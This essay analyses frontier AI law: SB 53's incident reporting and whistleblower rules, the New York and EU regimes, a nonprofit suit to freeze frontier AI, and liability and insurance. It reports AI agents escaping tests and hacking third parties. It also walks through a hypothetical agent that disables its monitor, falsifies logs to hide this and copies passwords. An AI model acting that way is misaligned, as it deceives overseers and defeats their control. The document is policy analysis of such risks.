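Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident". In the first, someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to injury or death. In the second, a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to injury or death. In the third, a catastrophic risk causes harm. In the fourth, a model uses deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The fourth kind requires no injury, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

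California decided that the Hugging Face attack did not meet this threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That is a reasonable reading of the law's wording, since nobody was hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth category is arguable, because ExploitGym tested hacking and was not designed to make agents deceive OpenAI, but a break-in need not involve deceiving the developer. The law therefore did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

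Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had earlier proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have given developers 72 hours to report incidents such as a model acting on its own in a way that clearly increased the risk of a catastrophe. This requirement would probably have covered the attack. Pho reports that Wiener now thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

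### What developers must publish

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how the company sets its danger thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. The framework must also cover models that the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model will get round the people and software overseeing it. The law sets no particular standards for these disclosures, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, so a company with a weak framework can comply fully.

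The duty to follow the framework matters more than the duty to publish it. Before 2026, a company that broke its own safety rules mainly risked embarrassment, unless somebody was hurt or could show that the company had misled them. Now it can be fined even if no harm follows. This makes specific promises more valuable to the public, but also riskier for the company, so its lawyers have more reason to prefer vague ones.

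When a large developer releases a new or substantially changed frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders were involved, though it does not have to involve outsiders at all. If the company makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. It could therefore relax a limit, release a model the next day and explain the change a month later, although the summary published with the model might reveal the change sooner.

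The public learns much less about models that never leave the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it proposes, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. This requirement addresses a real risk, since the July attack came mostly from an unreleased research model. But the summaries will help only if the company has assessed the right thing.

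### One incident, from discovery to report

A hypothetical developer with $2 billion in annual revenue uses its newest model to write the company's own software. Nobody has been hurt, but on 1 March 2027 an engineer discovers that an AI agent has switched off the program monitoring it, written false log entries to hide this, and copied passwords for other servers.

Only the fourth kind of incident could apply. The agent deceived the developer to defeat its monitoring, and did so during ordinary work. The safety team must still decide whether this showed materially increased catastrophic risk. The team might reasonably say no if the passwords opened a server that held nothing important, but could hardly say no if they opened the system that stores the company's most dangerous model.

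In that case, the company has until 16 March, 15 days after the discovery, to tell the Office of Emergency Services. On the form, the company gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the model was being used internally. If the agent had also got into a hospital's equipment and put patients in imminent danger, the company would have 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority, such as the police.

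The report is exempt from California's public records law. The office can pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the public might see only an anonymous entry in an annual summary. If the company fails to report, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, which this developer earns in about four and a half hours.

The deadline also gives developers little reason to look for incidents. It runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, so if nobody reads the logs until June, the report is not due until June. The company would be at fault only if it had promised in its framework to check the logs sooner. A rule like this can even make Ramakrishnan's problem slightly worse, because a company that discovers an incident now has a legal duty to report it, which it could have avoided by not looking.

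### The engineer who wants to tell someone

An engineer may disagree with a safety team's decision that an incident is not reportable. SB 53 bans retaliation against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or people inside the company with power to act, but this protection does not cover leaks to journalists.

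A "covered" employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A software engineer who finds evidence of a danger in a log by chance might not qualify. Critics say that late amendments narrowed the group of people the law protects (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a breach of SB 53, but it gives them much less protection when they report a danger that breaks no rule. This gap is serious because the technology is changing faster than the rules.

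The law strongly protects the employees it covers. Once an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can order temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and an appeal does not suspend the order. This can give employees the quick protection that David Lochridge lacked at OceanGate.

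Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates. Officers and directors must see these reports at least once a quarter, except any that accuse them personally.

### Who decides which risk is acceptable

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would still have made the first decision about whether a model could be released, but the attorney general could have asked a court to overrule it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law much closer to California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department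 of Financial Services will oversee developers.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives officials more influence. Signing is voluntary, but the code explains how to meet compulsory duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has refused. The safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

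A company that signs the chapter must decide in advance how much of each risk it would accept, justify that level and leave a margin for error. If a model exceeds the level, the company must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk. It must normally let independent evaluators test the model, and it must send its reasoning to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can demand more information, run its own tests on the model and, as a last resort, require the company to withdraw it.

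| | California | New York, as amended | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides which risk is acceptable | The company | The company | The company, but the Commission can challenge it |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

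For the developer with $2 billion of revenue, the European maximum is $60 million, enough for its directors to notice. The EU makes the company set a risk limit and defend it to officials who can reject it. The FAA goes further in rocket licensing by setting the limit on expected casualties itself, but officials would have to invent such a figure for AI because nobody can yet calculate one.

The EU's AI Act has a gap that California's rules do not, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before they reach the market. OpenAI could therefore argue that its research model was never subject to the Act, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran some of the agents, was already on sale.

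### Enforcement so far

Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model so good at hacking. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act independently for long periods, and that its framework's wording was ambiguous. OpenAI may well be right, but its reply shows how an unclear promise can protect the company that wrote it.

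The group made a second accusation in September, after OpenAI released its Astra models. It said the company had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the group is right about the promise, this accusation should be easier to check than the first, because anyone can look for the published assessments.

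Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack is California's most important action against an AI developer so far, but its first page does not cite SB 53. One reason may be that the many small penalties for unfair competition could add up to far more than SB 53's $1 million per violation. SB 53 overlaps with unfair competition law because it also prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

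Bonta had to subpoena OpenAI for information about its incidents, and he accuses the company of withholding details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). A broader duty to report would have given the state at least the basic facts of the incidents OpenAI knew about, but it would not have revealed those OpenAI had missed.

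In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company's request that the law "be amended to expand safeguards". OpenAI may have learned from the attack, or it may have expected stricter rules anyway and wanted to help write them. Legislators can judge the proposal on its merits without knowing OpenAI's motive.

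### Washington and the states

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, and Ziosi reports that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Many people in the technology industry and the Trump administration would prefer one national rule. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed long freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws his administration considers onerous.

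A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so in March 2026 the White House also asked Congress to override state laws it thought burdened AI development. In November, Ziosi still described the federal government as grappling with how to govern frontier AI, and suggested that it use California's experience as evidence.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and if a court strikes down one part, the rest stays in force. The Office of Emergency Services can also let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of California's, if the federal rule is at least as strict. This answers much of the complaint that companies have to file the same report many times. If a federal law cancelled the state rules without replacing them, liability would be the main check on frontier developers, and it would give them the incentive Ramakrishnan describes not to look for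 danger.

### Are these laws too weak or too strong?

Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, thinks companies need outside rules to keep the benefits of a new technology well above its risks. *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (Strine, 2025) compares an unregulated market to a badly refereed football match, in which even the cleanest players commit fouls by the second half. Strine notes that shareholders in tobacco, asbestos, leaded petrol and opioid companies often took profits for years and never had to return them when the harm became clear. He also thinks a company's ignorance of how its AI works should be "the exact opposite of a defense", though he does not expect managers to understand every detail.

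This judge spent his career on the law of directors and shareholders, yet he does not expect them to solve this problem. His examples are good evidence that companies can profit for a long time from products that harm other people. They are weaker evidence about how strict a rule should be, because he chose cases in which regulation came too late. A list of useful products that needless regulation delayed would support looser rules. He also writes that no urgent problem needs AI developed in "a rapid, careless way". Few people would defend carelessness, but speed alone can be valuable, for example if it gets a drug to patients a year earlier.

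Strine worries that companies will spend money to weaken the rules meant to restrain them. He wants American companies to get approval from a large majority of shareholders before spending money on politics. SB 53's history gives this worry some support, because the tech industry's lobbying weakened the bill before it passed, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

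Other critics fear that regulation will benefit large companies because they can afford it and their smaller rivals cannot. They might suspect this motive behind OpenAI's request for a tougher law. But the objection is weak against SB 53, because start-ups with less than $500 million of revenue are exempt from most of the law and the biggest companies were already publishing frameworks. A large developer has to spend some staff time and produce a few documents, which costs very little compared with training a model. The objection would be much stronger against a law that required every developer to get a licence before training, since a small company might run out of money while it waited.

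SB 53 also doesn't slow useful work much, because a developer does not need permission to release a model and can publish its report the same day. The greater danger is that the rules will become outdated. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations may exclude smaller models that better training methods have made dangerous, and may include models that have become ordinary. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

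Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the case for starting with disclosure, which builds evidence for later rules without freezing a technology that many people find valuable. Ziosi similarly argues that legislators who act early may entrench a bad policy and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm, so it makes sense to let companies design their own precautions while the state collects evidence and verifies their claims. This is a good reason to pass a modest law first, but only if regulators get the evidence they need, and SB 53's definition of an incident excludes most near misses. If regulators learn only about deaths, billion-dollar losses and proven deception, they will learn very little before a disaster happens.

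Aviation has a better way of getting people to report danger. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes and near misses to a confidential system run by NASA. If they report within ten days, the FAA generally does not fine them or suspend their licence for an unintentional breach, though accidents and crimes are excluded. The system receives many reports of events that hurt nobody, and others can learn from them.

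California could offer something similar to AI developers. A company that promptly reported an escaped agent would receive some protection from fines, while one that hid the escape, or had never set up monitoring that could detect it, would pay far more than $1 million. Victims should keep their right to sue, because reporting an escape shouldn't release a company from liability for the harm it caused. The risk of lawsuits would still give companies some reason not to look for escapes, so the state would also need inspectors who could examine a developer's logs without waiting for a report.

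## The lawsuit to halt frontier AI development

Neither California nor New York law lets officials forbid a company from training a more capable AI model. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a judge in San Francisco to impose such a ban on Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two of SpaceX's AI companies. Their lawsuit argues that the companies must stop because nobody knows how to control the systems they are trying to build. If they are right, taking care at every step doesn't justify continuing.

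### What the nonprofits want

The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. Like California's attorney general in his own suit against OpenAI, they rely on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on the doctrine of public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful:

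- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems
- developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks) or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the nonprofits want a court order that would bar each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than the best system it had on the day of the complaint. The order would also bar the companies from letting AI systems conduct or direct research into more capable ones by themselves. Existing models could stay on sale.

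Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* lists things that AI agents have already done. These include the attack on Hugging Face, the breach of Australian health data, the false tip to the Philadelphia police, an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, and the bypassing of a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. The nonprofits also quote the companies' leaders on the future.

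The incidents are good grounds for making companies isolate and monitor their agents. A freeze on capability would not prevent more incidents, because the models already in use could still cause them. The nonprofits need the leaders' forecasts to justify a freeze.

Other plaintiffs have asked for less. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, and in September asked the judge to stop the company from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026).

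| Plaintiff | Defendant | Order sought on future models |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | OpenAI | No new models without outside oversight |
| Eight states | OpenAI | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values |
| Four nonprofits | Five developers | No models more capable than those of 12 November 2026, and no research run by AI into better ones |

A judge could grant Florida's request without deciding whether frontier AI is too dangerous to build, because the overseers would examine each model. An earlier plaintiff in Hawaii made an even narrower request, writing in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that he was only asking OpenAI to meet safety standards it had publicly endorsed.

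### Did the companies know of the danger?

The nonprofits can win under the Unfair Competition Law without proving recklessness. But they accuse the companies of "knowingly" creating a catastrophic risk, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026). The Florida Attorney General had already accused Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of "reckless and willful conduct".

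Reckless endangerment is the offence closest to these accusations. Under the Model Penal Code, a person commits it by recklessly doing something that may put someone else in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody gets hurt. Firing a gun into the air above a crowd is a typical example. California has no general offence of this kind, though New York and many other states do, and nobody has charged an AI company with it. It is still a useful test of whether taking a risk was wrong, regardless of how things turned out.

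Awareness of the risk looks easy to show. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that he saw about a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". Altman said in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and that there would be great companies in the meantime. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has spoken of "civilization destruction". Researchers at Google DeepMind wrote that artificial general intelligence could plausibly arrive by 2030 and could do harm that would "permanently destroy humanity".

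These statements vary in strength. Altman's is more than a decade old and sounds partly like a joke. The nonprofits also quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, but he said only that superhuman AI raised "many important concerns", including whether humanity would stay in control. His statement shows that he had thought about the danger but doesn't show that he thought it likely.

Even Amodei's number is weaker evidence than it seems. It covers everything that anyone might do with AI, and "really, really badly" could mean a dictatorship or a terrible war as well as extinction. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) notes that he put the chance of a good outcome at 75 per cent. He could also say, as Anthropic always has, that the company's work makes the bad outcome less likely. A prosecutor would have to show that he knew his own company was adding to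 the danger.

### Is the risk substantial?

Forecasts of an AI catastrophe vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, people with a record of accurate predictions put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while specialists in AI risk put it at 3 per cent. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction was 5 per cent.

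The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that such numbers are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no similar past events from which to work out a rate, as there are for car crashes, and no accepted theory from which to calculate one. They see the forecasts as feelings written as percentages. This is a strong objection to treating 25 per cent as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the true chance is low, and it applies equally to claims that the chance is negligible.

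The harm is so large that a much smaller probability might be enough to make the risk substantial. Suppose one company's work adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance that AI kills everyone. With about 8 billion people alive, that is 800,000 expected deaths. A jury could call this risk substantial because the Code refers to the "nature and degree" of a risk.

Multiplying a guessed probability of extinction by 8 billion people can make almost any activity look unacceptable. In 2008 two men sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists rebutted this by pointing out that cosmic rays have caused more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying anything. AI developers have no comparable evidence that their work is safe, and many of the people who take the danger seriously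 are building the technology.

In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) thinks the evidence that AI systems get around their controls is credible but the claims about extinction are speculative. He objects that the nonprofits treat not fully understanding a system as being unable to control it. Nobody can fully predict how an aircraft or a drug will behave either, but we manage those risks by testing and monitoring.

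He is right that understanding and control are different. But an aircraft maker can point to millions of flights and a regulator's certificate, while OpenAI's agents escaped from isolated tests at least twice in three months. Those escapes are evidence that developers can lose control of a model, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if the model were far more capable. Enough specialists see a real danger that, on balance, the risk seems substantial. The harder question is whether anything could justify taking it.

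### The case for taking the risk

Amodei made the best-known case for the benefits in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He suggested that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten. The philosopher Nick Bostrom went further in a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence. He compared developing it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone now alive will eventually die without it.

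This argument uses the same reasoning that excuses a surgeon, and it deserves a calculation. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, as generously as possible, that superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths. A year's delay would then cost 60 million lives. If we count only people now alive, and each life equally, the delay is worth it when it reduces the chance of extinction by more than

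60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points.

If AI would prevent only 6 million deaths a year, the threshold falls to 0.075 percentage points. If the chance of extinction were anywhere near 25 per cent, a one-year delay that removed a thirtieth of the risk would be worthwhile. If it were 0.38 per cent, no delay could meet the higher threshold, but one that reduced the risk enough could still meet the lower. A delay is worthless if nobody makes AI safer during it. Bostrom concludes that, on many assumptions, developers should move quickly until they can build superintelligence and then pause briefly before using it fully, whereas the nonprofits want them to stop much sooner.

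The surgical comparison also leaves out consent. A surgeon who believes an operation is the patient's best hope still has to ask the patient, but AI companies have not asked the people they may be endangering, many of whom are young and healthy and might prefer to wait.

Some of the danger may also be unnecessary. The nonprofits would let the companies keep selling today's models, so scientists could keep using them to look for drugs. The companies can reply that the largest benefits will come from systems that do not exist yet. They may well be right, but that justifies only the steps needed to get those benefits, and letting AI direct its own development at full speed may not be one of them.

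### If the careful companies stopped

AI companies most often defend taking the risk by arguing that if a company that cares about safety stopped, its rivals would build the same systems less carefully.

The argument for a more careful company joining the race can be sound. Suppose the companies already in the race would create a 20 per cent chance of disaster. A more careful company joins, with an even chance of reaching superintelligence first, and its system would carry only a 10 per cent chance of disaster. The overall chance falls to 15 per cent. But if its arrival makes the others hurry and raises their figure to 30 per cent, the overall chance returns to 20 per cent.

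History suggests the second of these effects is real. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google. Some OpenAI staff left over safety concerns and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, started xAI in 2023, the same year he signed a letter calling for a pause. Each company was supposed to be better than the ones before it, and each has added to the pressure on the others. That doesn't prove the race would be safer without them.

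Competition is also a poor excuse for skipping a precaution that would barely slow the company down. It can explain the decision without justifying it, like BP's need to save a day's rig time. A company that skips a precaution because its competitors do can still be reckless, just as a driver who speeds because everyone else does can be.

By suing five companies at once, the nonprofits have partly answered the argument that halting one company would help its rivals. If a judge stopped all five, none could gain on the others, though developers in China and elsewhere could. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered Florida's request by saying that the company supported policies for "the entire AI industry – not just one company", an objection that doesn't fully apply to this lawsuit.

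A judge or a legislature could impose a common limit on the companies, which they can't safely agree on among themselves. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users from two states have sued four of the developers, all except Meta, claiming that they broke competition law when they publicly agreed to slow down. These four now face that lawsuit as well as the one over developing AI too fast.

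### Are the cautious companies reckless too?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the differences between AI companies hardly matter. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow their models by training and cannot reliably choose the models' goals. They think a superintelligence built this way would almost certainly kill everyone. If they are right, a company that tests thoroughly and publishes its results is still reckless, because those precautions would not make a superintelligence safe to build.

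This conclusion follows if their estimate is close to correct and other companies would not build the same thing anyway. People who put the danger at a few per cent can reasonably think that Anthropic's caution matters a lot. But a company should not automatically get the benefit of that doubt. If it justifies its work by being safer than its rivals, it should be able to show how that work has lowered the total danger, and evidence about its own safeguards is only part of that.

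A prosecution today would probably fail on the last part of the Code's test, which requires a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. President Trump has encouraged fast development and has largely let the companies police themselves. In September OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord that calls for developers to commission outside safety checks but has no deadlines or penalties. Jurors may be reluctant to convict executives for doing what the government has urged. Even so, a whole industry can be careless, as Learned Hand pointed out about the tugs without radios, and so can a government that wants to win a race.

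### Candour or confession?

The nonprofits treat the executives' warnings as admissions of recklessness. The warnings prove that the executives knew of the risk, but knowing of a risk is only part of recklessness. A surgeon who tells a patient that nine in ten people die in an operation also knows the risk, and we would think much worse of a surgeon who didn't tell the patient.

Part of the answer depends on whom the warning helps. A patient warned of a treatment's risks can refuse it, and a passenger on *Titan* could have stayed ashore if OceanGate had described the dangers fully. A member of the public who reads that Amodei sees a 25 per cent chance of disaster can't opt out, though the warning can still help voters and legislators to act. The company deserves more credit for the warning if it also supports rules that would bind it, and less if its lobbyists oppose them.

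The speaker's later actions also matter. The BP engineer who wrote that a missing precaution would "probably be fine" recognised a risk and did nothing about it. An executive who names a danger and then delays a model, pays for safeguards or lets in outside evaluators can much more credibly say the warning was meant as a reason for care. If the executive speeds up instead, the warning is evidence against him.

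The most recent warning that the nonprofits quote is the weakest evidence of guilt. In a document filed for its share sale on 10 November, Anthropic wrote that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too great for the entire insurance industry to cover. Securities law requires a company to tell investors about serious risks, and lawyers tend to list every one they can think of. Treating such a list as an admission of guilt would therefore punish the company for obeying the law.

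Courts have a practical reason to be careful, because executives will stop giving honest estimates of danger if those estimates can be used as evidence at trial, just as liability can discourage a company from testing. For a similar reason, American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, since companies might otherwise put off repairs. No such rule protects forecasts, and excluding them completely would go too far, since it would hide the best evidence in cases like BP's. A sensible judge could admit an estimate as proof that the executive knew of the danger, while telling the jury that knowing of it is not a fault.

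### Why a judge may refuse

Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. None had filed an answer by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny. Microsoft's reply to an earlier suit against it and OpenAI suggests how the companies will respond. PC Gamer's *Microsoft says AI data privacy lawsuit 'devotes 198 pages to doomsday hyperbole'* reported that Microsoft's lawyers complained of "doomsday hyperbole" and said the plaintiffs had not identified any harm they had individually suffered.

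The Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they meet this requirement because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. That may be enough, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna after its staff spent 200 to 250 hours responding to a policy that threatened its work. Time spent on the lawsuit itself did not count. Public Citizen, which works on many subjects, can make this argument more easily than a group set up to campaign about AI, since responding to AI is already that group's work.

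A harder problem is that the catastrophe has not happened. The lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that anyone could sue to stop one in advance. A federal appeals court rejected the collider suit in 2010 because a speculative fear of future harm did not entitle the plaintiffs to sue. Federal standing rules do not bind California's courts, and state law lets judges stop someone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition. But judges usually want to see that a future harm is highly probable before they forbid anything.

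The nonprofits' most useful precedent may be from Illinois. In 1981 the state's supreme court upheld an order to close a toxic waste site above an abandoned coal mine and remove the waste, although state officials had licensed the site and it had not yet poisoned anyone. Experts had testified that the ground would sink and the chemicals would probably escape. One of the judges added that courts should require a lower probability of harm when the possible harm is greater, which is close to Hand's formula. The nonprofits need a court to accept that view, because their experts cannot predict an AI catastrophe as confidently as engineers who have measured the subsidence above a mine can predict a leak.

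The companies can also argue that this is a question for legislators. California judges may decline an unfair competition case that would require them to make complicated economic policy, and plaintiffs can't use the unfair competition statute to challenge conduct that the legislature has specifically permitted. California's AI safety law lets developers train and release models as long as they publish and report certain things, so the companies will probably say that the legislature has already permitted their conduct. The nonprofits can answer that requiring reports on an activity doesn't make it lawful, just as requiring drivers to report accidents doesn't permit them to cause accidents.

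Finally, the judge would have to enforce the order. Someone would have to decide whether a new model that is better at medicine but worse at hacking is "more capable" than an old one. The ban could also stop a company from replacing a dangerous model with a safer, more capable one. An order to stop particular practices until independent evaluators had checked the safeguards would be easier to apply, and the evidence of escaped agents supports it much better. The nonprofits therefore seem unlikely to get a freeze, though they could win a narrower order.

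### Paying for the danger

The law can also impose strict liability for activities that are dangerous however carefully people carry them out. A company that blasts rock with explosives, for example, may continue to do so and profit from it, but generally has to pay for any damage even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which remain highly risky even when everyone takes care and which few people engage in.

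Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should apply strict liability to the training and deployment of advanced AI. A negligence claim requires the victim to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, which is hard when nobody knows how to make the model safe. Strict liability makes the developer pay for the harm even if the victim can't identify one, so the developer has a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought of, and to ask whether it should build the model at all.

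Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability because AI creates large benefits that its makers do not capture. Suppose a model would bring society $1 billion of benefits, including $200 million for the developer, and would do $300 million of harm that no reasonable precaution could prevent. Society would gain $700 million from the release, but under strict liability the developer would have to pay for the harm, so it would lose $100 million and withhold the model. Under negligence a careful developer would owe nothing and would release it. The figures are plausible, since the economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations.

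A negligence rule can fail in the opposite direction. If the same model brought benefits of only $250 million, its release would leave society $50 million worse off. The developer would still earn its $200 million, and it would owe nothing because it had taken every reasonable precaution. In theory a court could find that the release itself was negligent, but courts usually consider how a company did something rather than whether it should have done it. Negligence is therefore poorly suited to judging a whole activity, which is what the nonprofits want a court to do.

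Ramakrishnan's argument is persuasive for everyday harm, such as bad advice from a model that helps millions of people. It is less persuasive for losses of control or help with weapons, where the benefits would have to be enormous to compare with the possible harm. Legislators could keep the negligence standard for everyday harm and impose strict liability for the other two. They could also subsidise research whose benefits the developers don't capture.

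### Damages for a disaster that did not happen

Neither rule does much about a disaster too large for the developer to pay for. The company in the earlier example is worth $100 billion and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, which it could prevent for $1 billion. Even under strict liability, the company could lose only what it has, so other people would bear $9.9 trillion of the harm. At a 1-in-1,000 chance, that is $9.9 billion of expected harm that the company would never pay for.

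Weil's solution is to charge for this uninsurable risk when a related but smaller accident happens. Suppose the same fault also has a 1-in-10 chance of causing an accident that does $50 million of damage. If it does, the court would award the victims their $50 million and add punitive damages of

$9.9 billion ÷ 1/10 = $99 billion.

Before the accident, the company would face a 1-in-10 chance of paying $99 billion, or $9.9 billion on average, so spending $1 billion on the precaution would be an easy decision.

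The reasoning is sound, but a court could hardly apply it today. The award is 1,980 times the compensation, far above the ratios the Supreme Court normally accepts. It would also punish the company for endangering people outside the lawsuit, which the Court does not let juries do directly. And Weil would allow it even against a company that had not been reckless. He accepts that this would be a large change in the law, so legislators would probably have to make it.

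The jury would also need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. If the true chance were 1 in 100,000, the correct award would be $990 million, and a jury that wrongly chose 1 in 1,000 would bankrupt a company that had imposed a much smaller risk. The forecasts in the nonprofits' complaint wouldn't help, because they concern the future of AI in general and the jury would need to know the risk from one fault in one model.

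The award also cannot exceed what the company owns. If the smaller accident had only a 1-in-100 chance of happening, the punitive damages would have to be $990 billion, nearly ten times the company's value. This is one reason Weil also wants developers to carry liability insurance.

### When insurance makes things safer

Insurance can reduce risk if the insurer inspects what it insures and charges careful customers less. After a series of boiler explosions in the nineteenth century, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company sent engineers to examine its customers' boilers. It spent much of its income on inspections because preventing explosions was cheaper than paying claims for them.

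This worked because the company saw enough explosions to learn what caused them, its engineers could tell a sound boiler from a weak one, and it could afford the losses. Where insurers can't measure the danger, they have less reason to reward precautions and may instead raise the price for everyone or refuse to cover the risk. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, American insurance scholars, have argued that insurers in many markets do much less to prevent harm than the theory predicts. Insurance can also make a company more careless if it leaves the company with nothing to lose.

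AI meets few of these conditions so far. Developers have had many escapes and break-ins but almost no large insured losses, and the models change every few months. An insurer might still help by requiring access to a developer's logs, or by refusing to cover any company that switched off its monitoring.

The size of the possible losses is another obstacle. The world's reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, have less than $1 trillion in capital, so they could not pay for a $10 trillion disaster. American nuclear operators partly address this problem by sharing losses. Each reactor site must carry about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident causes more damage than that covers, all the operators must contribute to a fund of roughly $16 billion. Every operator therefore has a reason to care how the others run their plants, and after the Three Mile Island accident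 in 1979, they set up an institute to inspect one another. A similar fund would give Anthropic a financial interest in OpenAI's safeguards, although its payments would still be limited.

Insurers whose coverage is capped at $20 billion have no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $20 billion or $10 trillion. Their inspections could still help prevent the larger disaster if it had the same causes as accidents they do pay for. Weil's punitive damages also depend on a smaller accident happening first. Courts and insurers could respond to agents that break out clumsily and do modest damage, but they would have no earlier accident to respond to if an agent behaved well until it could do enormous damage.
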